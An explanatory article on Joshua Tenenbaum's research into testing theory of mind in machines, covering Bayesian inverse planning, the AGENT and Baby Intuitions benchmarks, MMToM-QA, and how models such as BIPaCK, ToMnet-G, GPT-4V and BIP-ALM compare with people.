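# Joshua Tenenbaum's work on testing theory of mind in machines

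## What theory of mind is and what machines are compared with

Joshua Tenenbaum is a cognitive scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who builds computer models of how people understand the world and one another. His group tests machines on social reasoning because it wants AI systems that can do what human minds do. Tenenbaum argued in *A Conversation with Josh Tenenbaum* (2022) that much of what a human mind does is build models of other minds. The two best-known tests he coauthored are AGENT (2021), which grew out of experiments with infants, and MMToM-QA (2024), which contains questions about what a person in a household believes and wants. Both draw on older work in psychology and on a mathematical account of social reasoning that Tenenbaum and his collaborators have developed since the 2000s.

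Theory of mind is the ability to attribute goals, beliefs and other mental states to someone and to use them to explain and predict behaviour. The term goes back to research on apes by Premack and Woodruff, whose 1978 paper *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* applied it to any creature that attributes mental states to itself and others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because inferring them yields predictions about what others will do. Tenenbaum's group uses the term in much the same way. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) defines it as the human capacity for reasoning about mental states such as beliefs and desires. Read literally, that definition excludes machines, but a test can compare a machine's answers with people's.

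The related term "intuitive psychology" means people's everyday, largely untaught understanding of why others act as they do. Liu and Spelke (2016) describe a principle that researchers have long considered central to it, which is that people expect an agent (anyone or anything that acts on purpose) to seek rewards and keep costs low, given what the agent believes. Someone who walks past one café to reach another further away presumably likes the far one better or doesn't know that the near one is open. An observer has to weigh the first explanation, which is about desire, against the second, which is about belief.

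Psychologists study the belief half of theory of mind with the false-belief test, in which a child predicts what someone with a mistaken belief will think or do. Leslie (2000) retells the standard version. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Ann moves the marble to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look when she comes back. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally wants the marble and believes it is where she left it. If Ann had not moved the marble, the child could have answered correctly just by saying where it was, without considering what Sally believed.

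### Running a planner backwards

In the Sally-Anne story, the child knows what Sally wants and what she saw, and predicts what she will do. In everyday life, people more often have to do the reverse and work out why someone acted as they did. Tenenbaum's group explains this ability as Bayesian inverse planning, in which an observer infers a person's goals and beliefs by considering which ones would make the person's actions a sensible plan. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum developed the idea in detail in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009) and tested it on people who watched a dot move through a maze.

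The method starts with an ordinary planner, a program that turns a goal into actions. It needs the agent's position, the location of the walls, the possible moves and the penalty for each move. In the maze, the penalty is one unit for a step north, south, east or west, √2 units for a diagonal step, and one unit for standing still. The penalties stop when the agent reaches its goal. The planner calculates the total penalty for the rest of the journey after each possible move.

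A perfect planner would always choose the best move, but people are less reliable, so the model makes good moves likely rather than certain. The probability of a move is proportional to exp(β × value), where the value is minus the expected cost of reaching the goal. The parameter β sets how consistently the agent picks the best move. When β is large, the agent almost always takes the shortest route, and when β is near zero, it moves almost at random.

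The observer then runs the planner in the other direction with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The planner computes the first term on the right, which is the probability of these actions if the agent had this goal. The last term is the prior, the probability the observer gave the goal before seeing anything. The observer multiplies the two for every candidate goal and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

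In an invented example, a woman walks past an apple in plain view and opens the fridge. Suppose the planner gives that action a probability of 0.1 if she wants the apple and 0.8 if she wants juice, and the observer doesn't know which she prefers, so each goal has a prior of 0.5. The probability that she wants juice is then (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5), which is 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. The remaining 0.11 goes to the apple, because someone who wants the apple may still open the fridge. If the observer already knows that she picks apples nine times out of ten, the same action raises the probability of juice from 0.10 to only about 0.47, so the apple remains slightly more likely.

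To see whether people reason this way, Baker and his coauthors showed 16 participants animations of aliens in mazes and told them that each alien was heading for one of three goals, marked A, B and C. The animations stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. Some mazes had a wall with a gap that offered a shortcut to B. When an alien walked around the wall instead of through the gap, people rated B as less likely and the model also gave B a lower probability, because an alien that wanted B would have taken the shortcut.

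Baker and colleagues compared three versions of the planner with a cruder rule that the alien's goal is probably whatever it has just moved towards. In a second experiment, another 16 people saw the whole path and then judged what the alien's goal had been earlier on. The figures are correlations with people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match.

| What the model allows | Ratings during the walk | Ratings looking back |
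|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| A goal that may change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| A fixed goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The changing-goal planner scores highest, but during the walk it beats the latest-move rule by only 0.01. The two give nearly the same answer on most of the animations. They differ on a small group of trials in which the latest step fits A and B equally well. On those trials, people still rated A nearly twice as likely as B if the alien had earlier gone around the wall, while the latest-move rule, which uses only the last step, gave them about equal ratings. So a shortcut can earn a very high overall score, as it could on any test of a machine, and carefully chosen items are needed to expose it.

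### Adding beliefs

The aliens in the 2009 mazes could see everything, so their beliefs always matched the facts. A model like that can't represent a false belief like Sally's. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, added what the agent sees and believes. In their main example, a hungry student leaves his office on a campus with two parking spots for food trucks. He can see a Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one. Although no Mexican truck appears in the scene, people who watched this judged that he most wanted Mexican food and had wrongly believed that a Mexican truck was behind the building.

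The model gets there by a longer chain. It works out what the student can see from where he stands, how that sight changes his beliefs, and which move would then serve his desires at the least cost. For a single action, Bayes' rule becomes:

P(beliefs, desires, percepts, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation)

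The formula scores beliefs and desires together, so evidence about one changes the estimate of the other. The detour makes sense only for someone who hoped for food they liked more than Korean and thought it might be around the corner. His return shows that the food he hoped for was not Lebanese.

Across 73 such scenarios, the model's estimates correlated at 0.91 with people's ratings of desires and at 0.78 with their ratings of beliefs. Baker and colleagues then removed parts of the model to see what each contributed. When they made the model assume that the student's beliefs matched the facts, the correlation fell to about zero for beliefs, as one would expect, but also fell to 0.72 for desires. A rule based only on the student's movements, with weights fitted to the ratings, did about as well as the full model on beliefs (0.77) but much worse on desires (0.62).

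The results of a second experiment are harder to explain without theory of mind. This time participants could not see where the food carts were and had to infer it from the path of someone who could. The full model reached 0.91 and the movement rule 0.61, even though participants were asked about the carts and not about anyone's mind.

These good fits come from a small world in which agents move on simple grids. The analysis of the first experiment also leaves out five of the original 78 scenarios, in which the agent's behaviour was not consistent with rationality. The results are therefore better evidence of how people read sensible agents than of how they read confused ones. Baker and colleagues also claim only to describe what people's inferences compute, and the brain may reach the same answers by different steps that take less computation.

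Each of these models was written by hand for one kind of situation. In September 2026, Tenenbaum and three coauthors addressed what general knowledge lies behind all of them. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a theory of mind is like a small programming language, and that thinking about a particular situation is like writing a short program in it. The paper's example is memo, a working language with commands such as "knows", "wants", "thinks" and "chooses". Much of the theory consists of limits on which programs memo will run. For example, if Zoe does not know which bar Ali has gone to, memo will not run a program that sends her straight to the right bar.

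Chandra and his coauthors also describe "memo-junior", a reduced version of memo without the commands "thinks" and "observes". It can represent what people want and know, but not that they are mistaken. For example, if a candy box turns out to hold a pencil, a program in full memo predicts that a friend who has not looked inside will expect candy. The closest program in memo-junior predicts that the friend will expect a pencil, which is the answer three-year-olds typically give. Chandra and his coauthors call the proposal a sketch. Another language might fit adults better than memo does, and nobody has settled where theory of mind ends and other knowledge begins.

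### Human-level and human-like

Researchers scored the food-truck model on how closely it matched people's ratings, including their doubts. Most AI benchmarks, the standard sets of questions developers use to compare systems, instead have one official answer per question and score a system on the share it gets right. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025), which Tenenbaum coauthored, argues that these two kinds of scoring measure different things. A human-level system is as accurate as people, while a human-like system gives the same pattern of answers as people, including their errors, doubts and disagreements.

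A system can be human-level without being human-like, or human-like without being human-level. It might solve mathematics problems as accurately as people by methods no person would use, or it might score below people overall but get the same questions wrong. In the invented fridge example, a machine that answers "juice" with complete certainty gets the same mark as one that gives juice a probability of 0.89. If people give the apple some probability, only the second machine resembles them. A human baseline, the score that recruited people get on the same test items, is enough to show whether a system is human-level, but showing that it is human-like requires people's individual answers.

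Many benchmarks with human-sounding names come with no such answers, so Ying and her or his coauthors went and collected some.

Researchers recruited 117 people online to re-rate 30 items from each of nine benchmarks, and collected 2,685 ratings, about ten per item. Two of the benchmarks, BigToM and ToMBench, cover theory of mind, and the other seven cover matters such as irony, dark humour and moral permissibility. Participants moved a slider from 0 to 100 for each option, instead of picking one, and then reported how confident they were.

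On average, participants agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time. Agreement was highest on simple ethical questions, at 88%, and lowest on a test of whether a remark is supportive, at 45%, where guessing would give 50%. In that test, the official answer for the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is "unsupportive", but participants rated the remark's supportiveness at 69 out of 100 on average. Many ratings fell in the middle of the scale, and the people who gave them were often confident, so these ratings didn't just reflect confusion.

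Ying and colleagues deliberately chose benchmarks on subjective matters, where people are most likely to differ, and they acknowledge that unclear wording can also spread answers out. The 69.7% figure therefore does not mean that three in ten official answers are wrong. But it does undercut the common inference that a machine that beats the human baseline answers as people do. If people match the official answers 70% of the time and a machine matches them 95% of the time, the machine has beaten the baseline by answering differently from people.

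Ying and colleagues recommend scoring machines against answers from enough real people, comparing the full spread of answers across a population, and recording each person's degrees of belief and uncertainty. They also want test designers to start from a theory of the ability being tested and to write richer tasks that bring out natural behaviour.

The false-belief test is their main example of a task with too little theory behind it. Psychologists devised it to find out when children reach a particular milestone, and a 2020 review by Beaudoin and colleagues counted 220 tasks and measures of theory of mind. Some claim that large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language, have a theory of mind because they pass false-belief tests. These claims therefore rest on a narrow sample of the available measures. The Sally-Anne story is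 also probably in the models' training text.

The recommendations do not apply in the same way to tasks such as theorem proving or predicting protein structure, where the aim is to do better than people, answers are right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks, and copying human mistakes could be counterproductive. Theory of mind includes some questions with answers of this kind and some without. Sally will look in the basket even if most respondents say the box, but there is no answer key for exactly how strongly a student's detour suggests that he wanted Mexican food.

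## The AGENT test of expectations that infants have

Infants can't answer questions about Sally's marble, so psychologists measure how long they look at things. Infants tend to look longer at events they did not expect, so researchers can infer what they did expect. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) describes a well-known 1998 experiment by the psychologist Amanda Woodward. Infants of five and nine months saw a hand reach repeatedly for a ball on the left and ignore a bear on the right. After the toys changed places, the infants looked longer when the hand reached left for the bear than when it reached right for the ball. They looked longer even though the leftward movement was more familiar, so they had apparently expected the hand to go for the same toy and not the same place.

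In *AGENT*, Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021), including Tenenbaum and the infant researcher Elizabeth Spelke, turned experiments like this one into a test for machines. Each trial starts with one or more familiarization videos, in which an animated sphere, cone or cube (the agent) moves through a small 3D world of walls, ramps and gaps to reach an object. A test video then shows the same agent acting either in keeping with what it did before (the "expected" version) or not (the "surprising" version). The machine has to rate how surprising the test video is. AGENT doesn't test understanding of false beliefs, which children develop later.

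### Four scenarios and their controls

The goal preferences scenario follows Woodward's experiment. The agent goes to one of two objects during familiarization, and in half of the test videos the objects have switched sides. The outcome is surprising if the agent goes to the other object.

In the action efficiency scenario, the agent first gets past an obstacle, for example by jumping over a wall. In the simplest test, the wall is gone, and the agent either takes the direct route or, surprisingly, makes the same jump with nothing in its way. The scenario follows a 1995 study in which György Gergely and colleagues showed 12-month-olds a small circle jumping over a barrier.

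In the unobserved constraints scenario, a screen hides the middle of the agent's path. The agent jumps, disappears behind the screen and lands on the other side. The screen then falls, revealing either a wall that explains the jump or something that doesn't, such as an empty floor or a wall with a doorway.

The cost-reward trade-offs scenario comes from a 2017 study of ten-month-olds by Shari Liu, Tomer Ullman, Tenenbaum and Spelke. The agent crosses a medium obstacle to reach one object but gives up at a very large one. For a second object, it crosses an easy obstacle but gives up at a medium one. The test video shows both objects together for the first time, and the surprising outcome is that the agent picks the second.

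Each scenario contains several types of trial, 13 across all scenarios, and many of them prevent a machine from succeeding by a shortcut. In the basic wall-removal trial, for example, a machine could succeed by always expecting the straightest path, with no understanding of obstacles. Shu and colleagues therefore added trials in which a wall still blocks the way and the agent in the surprising video passes through it. A machine that relies on the straight-line rule will rate this impossible video as less surprising than the other.

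The dataset has 8,400 videos that make up 3,360 trials, and each video is between about 6 and 25 seconds long. Of the trials, 1,920 are for training, 480 for checking progress during development, and 960 for testing. The test trials form 480 pairs, each with an expected and a surprising video that follow the same familiarization. The training trials contain only expected videos, so a machine cannot learn from labelled examples what a surprising one looks like.

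### The score and the human baseline

A machine's score is the share of pairs in which it rates the surprising video higher than the expected one. Guessing gives 0.5. Only the order of the two ratings matters, so rating the surprising video 40 and the expected one 30 earns the same credit as rating them 95 and 5. The score can therefore show that a machine is human-level, but it provides little evidence of whether the machine is human-like.

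For the human baseline, Shu and colleagues recruited 300 people online and used 240 of the test trials. Ten people rated each trial on a scale from 0 ("not at all surprising") to 100 ("extremely surprising"). In every pair, the surprising video had a higher average rating than the expected one, for a score of 100%. A single observer scored 91%.

The lower figure probably understates what one attentive person can do. Each participant saw only one version of a scene, so the figure compares one person's rating of the surprising video with another person's rating of the expected one. Shu and colleagues first put everyone's ratings on a common scale, but that can't remove all the differences in how people use a slider. A machine that scores 0.96 does better than the estimate for one person but worse than the group average.

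### Two models

Shu and colleagues tested two models, neither of which was an LLM. BIPaCK, short for Bayesian Inverse Planning and Core Knowledge, combines the inverse planning of the earlier maze studies with a physics simulator. It first rebuilds the scene from simple shapes, with blocks for obstacles and balls for everything else. It then tries out many guesses about how much the agent values each object and how costly its movements are. For each guess, a planner looks for the path with the highest value of:

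reward of the object reached − total cost of the movements

The effort of a movement depends on the force it takes. Suppose that crossing a medium wall takes 5 invented units of effort. An agent that crosses it for a red object but not for a blue one must value the red object at more than 5 and the blue one at less. BIPaCK reaches such conclusions by comparing the path it planned under each guess with the path the agent took in the familiarization video. The likelihood of a guess is exp(−0.2 × distance between the two paths), so a guess quickly loses weight as its path departs from the agent's. For the test video, the model predicts a path from the guesses that remain, and its surprise rating is the average distance between the predicted path and the actual one.

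ToMnet-G extends ToMnet, a 2018 neural network that learns to predict what agents will do. It has no planner or physics simulator. It condenses the familiarization videos into a set of numbers that describe the agent, combines them with the opening state of the test video, and predicts a path. Training adjusts the network to bring its predicted paths closer to the real ones. Its surprise rating, too, is the gap between the predicted path and the actual one.

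Shu and colleagues first trained both models on every kind of trial. They then ran generalization tests, in which they left some kinds of trial out of the training and tested the models on those. In one test, they trained a separate model for each scenario without one of its trial types. In another, they trained a single model on three scenarios and tested it on the fourth.

| | Goal preferences | Action efficiency | Unobserved constraints | Cost-reward trade-offs | All |
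|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| BIPaCK, trained on everything | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| BIPaCK, one trial type left out | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| BIPaCK, one scenario left out | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| ToMnet-G, trained on everything | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| ToMnet-G, one trial type left out | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
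| ToMnet-G, one scenario left out | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

With full training, ToMnet-G scored 0.90, within 0.01 of a single person's score, but it did so partly by using a shortcut. In some goal preference trials, a harder obstacle stands in front of the object the agent likes less. ToMnet-G scored 1.00 on those trials, but only 0.57 and 0.67 where both objects were equally easy to reach. Shu and colleagues explain that agents in the first group of trials always move away from the harder obstacle, so the network could predict the path without working out what the agent preferred. ToMnet-G's scores across trial types also had a correlation of only 0.06 with people's, compared with 0.55 for BIPaCK.

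In the generalization tests, the network's lowest score was 0.05, on the trials in which the agent passes through a wall, after training only on the other action efficiency trials. It rated the wrong video as more surprising in 19 out of every 20 pairs, far more often than chance would produce. The likely cause is the training set. In those other trials, the wall was gone, out of the way, or low, or it had a door or bridge, so a roughly straight path was nearly always a good prediction. A path through a solid wall is closer to a straight line than a sensible detour is. When the network trained on the other three scenarios instead, it scored 0.85 on the same trials.

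BIPaCK's overall score fell by only 0.02 in both tests and stayed above that of a single person. It was weakest on low walls, where its score dropped to 0.75 in the harder test. It had misestimated the agent's costs and expected the agent to walk around a wall, but the agent jumped over it. In these results, the learned model fell well behind people when it had to generalize. BIPaCK, the structured model, did not, although it did slightly worse than people on unobserved constraints.

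### How much the comparison proves

BIPaCK's designers built in much of the knowledge that AGENT tests by giving it a planner, a physics simulator and the assumption that agents pursue objects. ToMnet-G had to learn all of this from 1,920 training trials, and Shu and colleagues write that training from scratch on their dataset alone will not work. The comparison is good evidence that knowledge of planning and physics helps a machine generalize, but weak evidence about whether a network could learn the same things from more or better data.

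The main results also rely on the exact position, size and colour of everything in the scene, taken from the program that made the videos. Both models received this information, so it doesn't explain the gap between them, but people had to watch the videos. In the unobserved constraints trials, the researchers also removed the screen from the scene description and filled in the hidden part of the path with a fitted curve. In effect, the models judged whether a path suited a visible scene, which is easier than inferring that a screen hides something. Shu and colleagues acknowledge that real scenes will not come with accurate 3D descriptions, and leave open whether a machine could learn the physics built into BIPaCK. A later paper, *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025), suggests that a network can learn at least some of it by predicting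 ordinary video.

The Baby Intuitions Benchmark, which Gandhi and colleagues developed at the same time as AGENT, also tests machines on expectations that infants have about agents. Its agents are flat shapes that move around a maze seen from above, and eight familiarization videos precede each test. It includes expectations that AGENT does not cover, such as whether a new agent will share the first agent's preferences, and whether an agent will fetch a key when no barrier is in its way. Gandhi and colleagues tested three neural networks on object preferences. Two scored 48%, about chance, and mostly predicted that the agent would go to the nearer object. The third scored 26% because it had learned to expect the agent to return to the same place instead of the same object, the opposite of what Woodward's infants expected.

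Tenenbaum and others then built an inverse planning model for this benchmark, described in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022). The model learns over several videos what an agent likes and how efficiently it moves. It scored 99.7% on object preferences and about 95% or more on every other test. This model, too, received exact positions, and the researchers concede that such models take more conceptual and engineering work, which grows as the scenes become more realistic.

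Learned models have also improved. Hein and Diepold found in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants* that a video transformer, a newer type of neural network, matched infants more closely than the earlier networks did, though its errors still revealed problems. Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2023) reported in *Neural Reasoning About Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions* the best results yet on three of the benchmark's five tasks, using a network that learns from examples. Learning from examples therefore can't by itself explain the failures of 2021.

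A high score on either benchmark also doesn't show that a machine has an infant's expectations. In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) showed 11-month-olds videos from the Baby Intuitions Benchmark. The main experiment had six tasks, with 47 to 49 infants on each. The infants looked longer at the unexpected outcome on two tasks, one about preferred objects and one about efficient paths, but showed no clear difference on the other four. The videos may partly explain this, since infants had no experience with the key, for example. Still, a model that gets nearly everything right on those four tasks matches the researchers' idea of sensible behaviour, not what these infants did. For AGENT, Shu and colleagues collected ratings only from adults, so its link to infants comes from the older experiments that inspired it.

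### Newer models

No one appears to have published results on AGENT or the Baby Intuitions Benchmark for a video model or LLM from 2025 or 2026, although researchers still use the surprise method on video models, as in *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026). A related study by Gao, Li and colleagues, *Vision Language Models See What You Want but not What You See* (2024), asked 37 multimodal models 100 questions about people's intentions, drawn partly from AGENT's animations. All the models beat chance, and the best, including GPT-4o, came close to human performance. But each question used one still image, so the models never had to predict a path or notice that one was odd. The same models did no better than chance at working out how a group of cans looked to a doll facing it from another angle.

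The closest recent test on video is *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (2026), by Ying, Huang and colleagues, again including Tenenbaum and Shu. It uses animations in which two shapes help, chase or block each other and push circles around. For 100 test videos, 200 people chose each shape's goal from a list of 36 and said whether the two shapes were friendly, neutral or adversarial. They correctly identified 78% of the goals and 89% of the relationships.

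A model called SIMPLE, which combines inverse planning with a physics simulator much as BIPaCK does, reproduced the spread of people's answers fairly well, with correlations of 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relationships. The correlations were below 0.6 for Google's multimodal model Gemini 2.5 Pro, for a graph neural network trained on the animations, and for an inverse planner without physics. The planner's low correlations suggest that planning alone is not enough when bodies push against each other. When the two shapes competed for the same object, SIMPLE identified only 59% of the goals, compared with 76% for people.

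The objection to BIPaCK applies more strongly here. SIMPLE received the exact paths of all the shapes, while Gemini received only the video and a written description of the rules. SIMPLE's simulator also appears to be the one that produced the animations, whereas Shu and colleagues gave BIPaCK a different physics engine from the one that made AGENT's videos. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, so its low correlation is weak evidence about the multimodal models of late 2026.

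## The MMToM-QA test of beliefs and goals

Unlike AGENT, MMToM-QA (Multimodal Theory of Mind Question Answering) includes questions about beliefs, including false ones, as well as goals. Earlier tests had used either video or text. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2024), including Tenenbaum and Shu, combined video with written descriptions because people can infer someone's mental state from whatever they see or hear about that person.

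The 134 test videos come from a household simulator called VirtualHome-Social. In each one, a person searches an apartment for an everyday object such as a plate or a bottle of wine. A planner chooses the person's actions, which average 36 per video. The person can see everything in their current room except what is inside closed containers.

Jin and colleagues wrote 600 questions about particular moments in these videos. Each question comes with the clip up to that moment and a text that lists what is in the apartment and what the person has done. A machine can receive both sources, only the text, or only the video. It then picks the more likely of two answers, neither of which is certain. The score is the share of correct picks, so guessing gives 50%.

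### What the questions ask

In one item, Emily walks from the bathroom into the kitchen, opens and closes a cabinet, and heads towards another. The question is whether she has been trying to get a cupcake or a wine glass. According to the text, a cupcake is in the microwave, none are in the cabinets, and a wine glass is on a kitchen table. In the video, Emily passes the wine glass without picking it up, and at the end she could be heading for the cabinets or the microwave.

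The correct answer is the cupcake. The video rules out the wine glass but can't show what is inside the microwave. The text gives the cupcake's location but not Emily's route. A careful reader might suspect from the text that she had noticed the glass, but the video makes this much clearer.

Emily's item is about a goal. In half of the questions, the machine is instead told what the person wants and has to infer what the person believes. In a false-belief item, Jennifer is about to open a living-room cabinet that holds a plate, a bag of chips and several other things, but no cupcake. If she has been trying to get a cupcake, does she think the cabinet contains one? The correct answer is yes, because opening the cabinet makes more sense if she expects to find a cupcake there. The machine has to infer Jennifer's mistake from what she does, whereas the child in the Sally-Anne test hears how Sally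 came to be mistaken.

The true-belief items are the same except that the object really is in the container. A third type of belief question covers a longer stretch of behaviour. For example, Charles wants a salmon, passes the fridge without checking it and keeps searching elsewhere, which suggests that he does not think there is one in the fridge. Each belief type has 100 questions.

The other 300 questions are about goals, with 75 of each of four types. In an updated-belief question, Mary opens a cabinet that contains a bag of chips, then closes it. The question is whether she wants the chips or a condiment bottle. She must want the bottle, since she would have taken the chips if she wanted them. To answer correctly, a machine has to recognize that Mary learned what was in the cabinet when she opened it.

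In another type of question, the person walks towards a container that holds something they have not yet seen, and that object is their likely goal. In a variant, the person does not think the object is in there, so they must want something else. The last type depends on the direction the person is walking. For example, William is walking towards a cabinet on the right side of the kitchen, and the dishwasher, which holds a dish bowl, is further along on that side. The correct answer is that he wants the dish bowl.

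A drawback of the fixed question types is that a machine could answer all 300 belief questions with one rule about where people look for things. In the true-belief and false-belief items, the correct answer is always that the person thinks the object is in the container they are about to open. In items like Charles's, it is always that the person does not think the object is in the container they passed. The rule is sensible, but a machine can follow it without tracking how anyone's beliefs change.

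### The answer key and the human baseline

The official answers come from what Jin and colleagues call an "ideal observer". This program has access to what the person has seen and to the planner that controls them. It simulates what the person would do under each combination of goal and belief, and rules out the combinations that do not fit the person's actions. Each question offers one explanation that fits and one that was ruled out.

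To check these answers, the researchers recruited 180 people online and tested them on 120 randomly chosen questions. Five people answered each question in each condition. They were right 93.0% of the time with both the text and the video, 82.5% with only the text and 68.9% with only the video. For every question, most of the participants who had both sources chose the official answer. The official answers are therefore better supported than those of the benchmarks that Ying and colleagues re-rated, where average agreement was about 70%.

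People did just as well on the true-belief and false-belief questions without the video, scoring about 96% on both. Their score on updated beliefs fell from 83.3% to 65.0%, and on William's type of question from 88.9% to 68.3%. These figures are rough because the 120 questions include only about 17 of each type. But they suggest that people need video least for false-belief questions, which most text-only tests rely on.

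### Scores far below chance

The models of the time did badly. OpenAI's GPT-4V, which accepts images, scored 44.0% with both sources, and the text-only GPT-4 scored 48.0% on the text. The scores by question type do not look like guessing, although the overall scores do. The table gives percentages for both sources together, and its last column shows the scores of BIP-ALM, the method that Jin and colleagues built.

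| | People | GPT-4V | BIP-ALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | 95.8 | 94.0 | 88.0 |
| False belief | 96.7 | 13.0 | 68.0 |
| Belief about a place passed earlier | 100 | 59.0 | 85.0 |
| Goal, given a true belief | 90.0 | 56.0 | 62.7 |
| Goal, given a false belief | 91.7 | 26.7 | 77.3 |
| Goal, given an updated belief | 83.3 | 4.0 | 72.0 |
| Goal, given future actions | 88.9 | 52.0 | 80.0 |

GPT-4V answered 13 of the 100 false-belief questions and 3 of the 75 updated-belief questions correctly. Random guessing between the two answers would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of scoring that low on either type. To be wrong this consistently, a model must be responding to some difference between the two answers in a way that leads it to the wrong one.

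Jin and colleagues think that GPT-4V confuses what a person believes with what is true. A model that answers belief questions by checking what is in the container will get the true-belief items right and the false-belief items wrong, which is close to what happened. They suggest, more tentatively, that the 4% score arose because GPT-4V treats the objects in the container the person has just opened as the only possible goals, and doesn't account for the person having looked inside and left them there. GPT-4 showed the same pattern on text alone, scoring 97% on true beliefs, 12% on false beliefs and 2.7% on updated beliefs.

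### How BIP-ALM works

BIP-ALM (Bayesian Inverse Planning Accelerated by Language Models) uses inverse planning, as BIPaCK does, but replaces the planner with a language model.

BIP-ALM first turns the video and the text into short symbolic statements. For the video, it builds a 3D map of each frame and records which objects are inside or close to which others. For the text, GPT-4 rewrites each sentence as a statement such as "In(apple, fridge)" or a command such as "walk towards kitchen". BIP-ALM then merges the two lists and, where they conflict, keeps the statement from the text.

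Next, BIP-ALM turns the two possible answers into two hypotheses, each with a goal and a belief. It represents a belief as a list of places where the person thinks the object could be. Every place starts out equally likely, and BIP-ALM updates the list according to what the person can see at each step.

A small language model, either GPT-J or LLaMA 2, then receives the goal, the state of the apartment and the list of possible places, and estimates how likely the person's action is. BIP-ALM does this for every action and multiplies the results:

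score of a hypothesis = P(current belief | earlier belief, what the person sees) × P(first action | goal, belief at the time) × … × P(latest action | goal, current belief)

It chooses the hypothesis with the higher score. In one item, Karen opens an oven that contains a cupcake and a plate, then closes it without taking anything. Opening the oven is more likely if she wants a plate, because there is one inside, but closing it and leaving the plate is more likely if she wants a salmon. The combined ratio for the two steps is 1.32 to 1 in favour of the salmon, which is the correct answer.

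For belief questions, BIP-ALM uses a slightly different comparison. Suppose Elizabeth wants a water glass and is about to open the microwave. BIP-ALM removes each place in turn from her list of possible places and checks how much less likely the action becomes. If removing the microwave lowers the probability most, it answers that she thinks the glass could be in there. There was actually no glass in the microwave, but BIP-ALM still got this item right, while GPT-4 got it wrong.

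With LLaMA 2, BIP-ALM scored 76.7% when given both video and text, 70.5% with text alone and 61.2% with video alone. It scored well above GPT-4V but about 16 points below people.

### Whether the comparison was fair

The language models inside BIP-ALM had an advantage over GPT-4 and GPT-4V because they had been trained on similar videos and the other two had not. Jin and colleagues tuned them on 20,000 examples from 1,000 other videos, which they made in the same simulator and labelled with the person's true goals and beliefs. The examples contained no test questions, but they taught the models how this simulated person behaves.

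Without the tuning, BIP-ALM scored 65.3% with GPT-J and 59.7% with LLaMA 2 when it had both sources, and about 61% with either model on text alone. Both models are far smaller than GPT-4, so the method clearly helps. But its advantage over GPT-4 depends on the prompt. When Jin and colleagues gave GPT-4 two example questions with answers, its score on the text rose from 48.0% to 66.2%, above every score of the untuned BIP-ALM. GPT-4 still got none of the updated-belief questions right. SymbolicToM, an earlier method that passes GPT-4 only the relevant sentences, reached 63.0% without examples.

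The researchers also fine-tuned a multimodal model, Video-LLaMA 2, on the training videos, but its accuracy stayed at chance (47.5%). This is a weak control because they trained the model to describe scenes and actions, not to predict what someone with a given goal and belief would do.

BIP-ALM also had help from the simulator, which supplied exact object outlines and body positions, and from GPT-4, which read the text. The answer key also comes from a program that reasons backwards from the planner's actions, much as BIP-ALM does. A method that shares that program's assumptions about how people act will tend to give the same answers.

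An extra test addresses part of this objection. Three people who had never used the simulator controlled the character in two new apartments, pursuing goals the researchers assigned. This produced 40 videos and 120 questions. With both sources, BIP-ALM scored 77.0% on them, about the same as before, and GPT-4V scored 48.9%. So BIP-ALM does not depend on the planner's particular behavior. The test is small, though, and uses the same kind of search and the same question types, and Jin and colleagues report no human baseline for it.

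### Inverse planning without the tuning

Two methods from 2025 do without training on the simulator. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, let an LLM set up the inverse planning as well as estimate the probabilities. Jin and his coauthors had decided in advance that the relevant variables were a goal and a belief about where an object is. AutoToM starts with the latest action and as few mental variables as possible. The LLM suggests a few values for each variable and estimates how likely they are, and AutoToM then calculates the probability of each answer. If the result is too uncertain, it adds another variable or goes back one more step in time. It judges each candidate model by:

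utility = −(uncertainty of the answer) − α × (number of mental variables)

The uncertainty is the entropy of the two answers' probabilities, which is highest when both answers are equally likely. The constant α sets the penalty for a more complicated model.

With GPT-4o as its LLM, AutoToM scored 75.5% on MMToM-QA, while GPT-4o alone scored 44.0% on the same input. Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 50.8% and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored 43.8%. The GPT-4o comparison is better evidence for inverse planning than the original comparison, because it tests the same untuned LLM with and without that method. When the researchers specified the variables by hand, AutoToM's score rose only to 79.8%.

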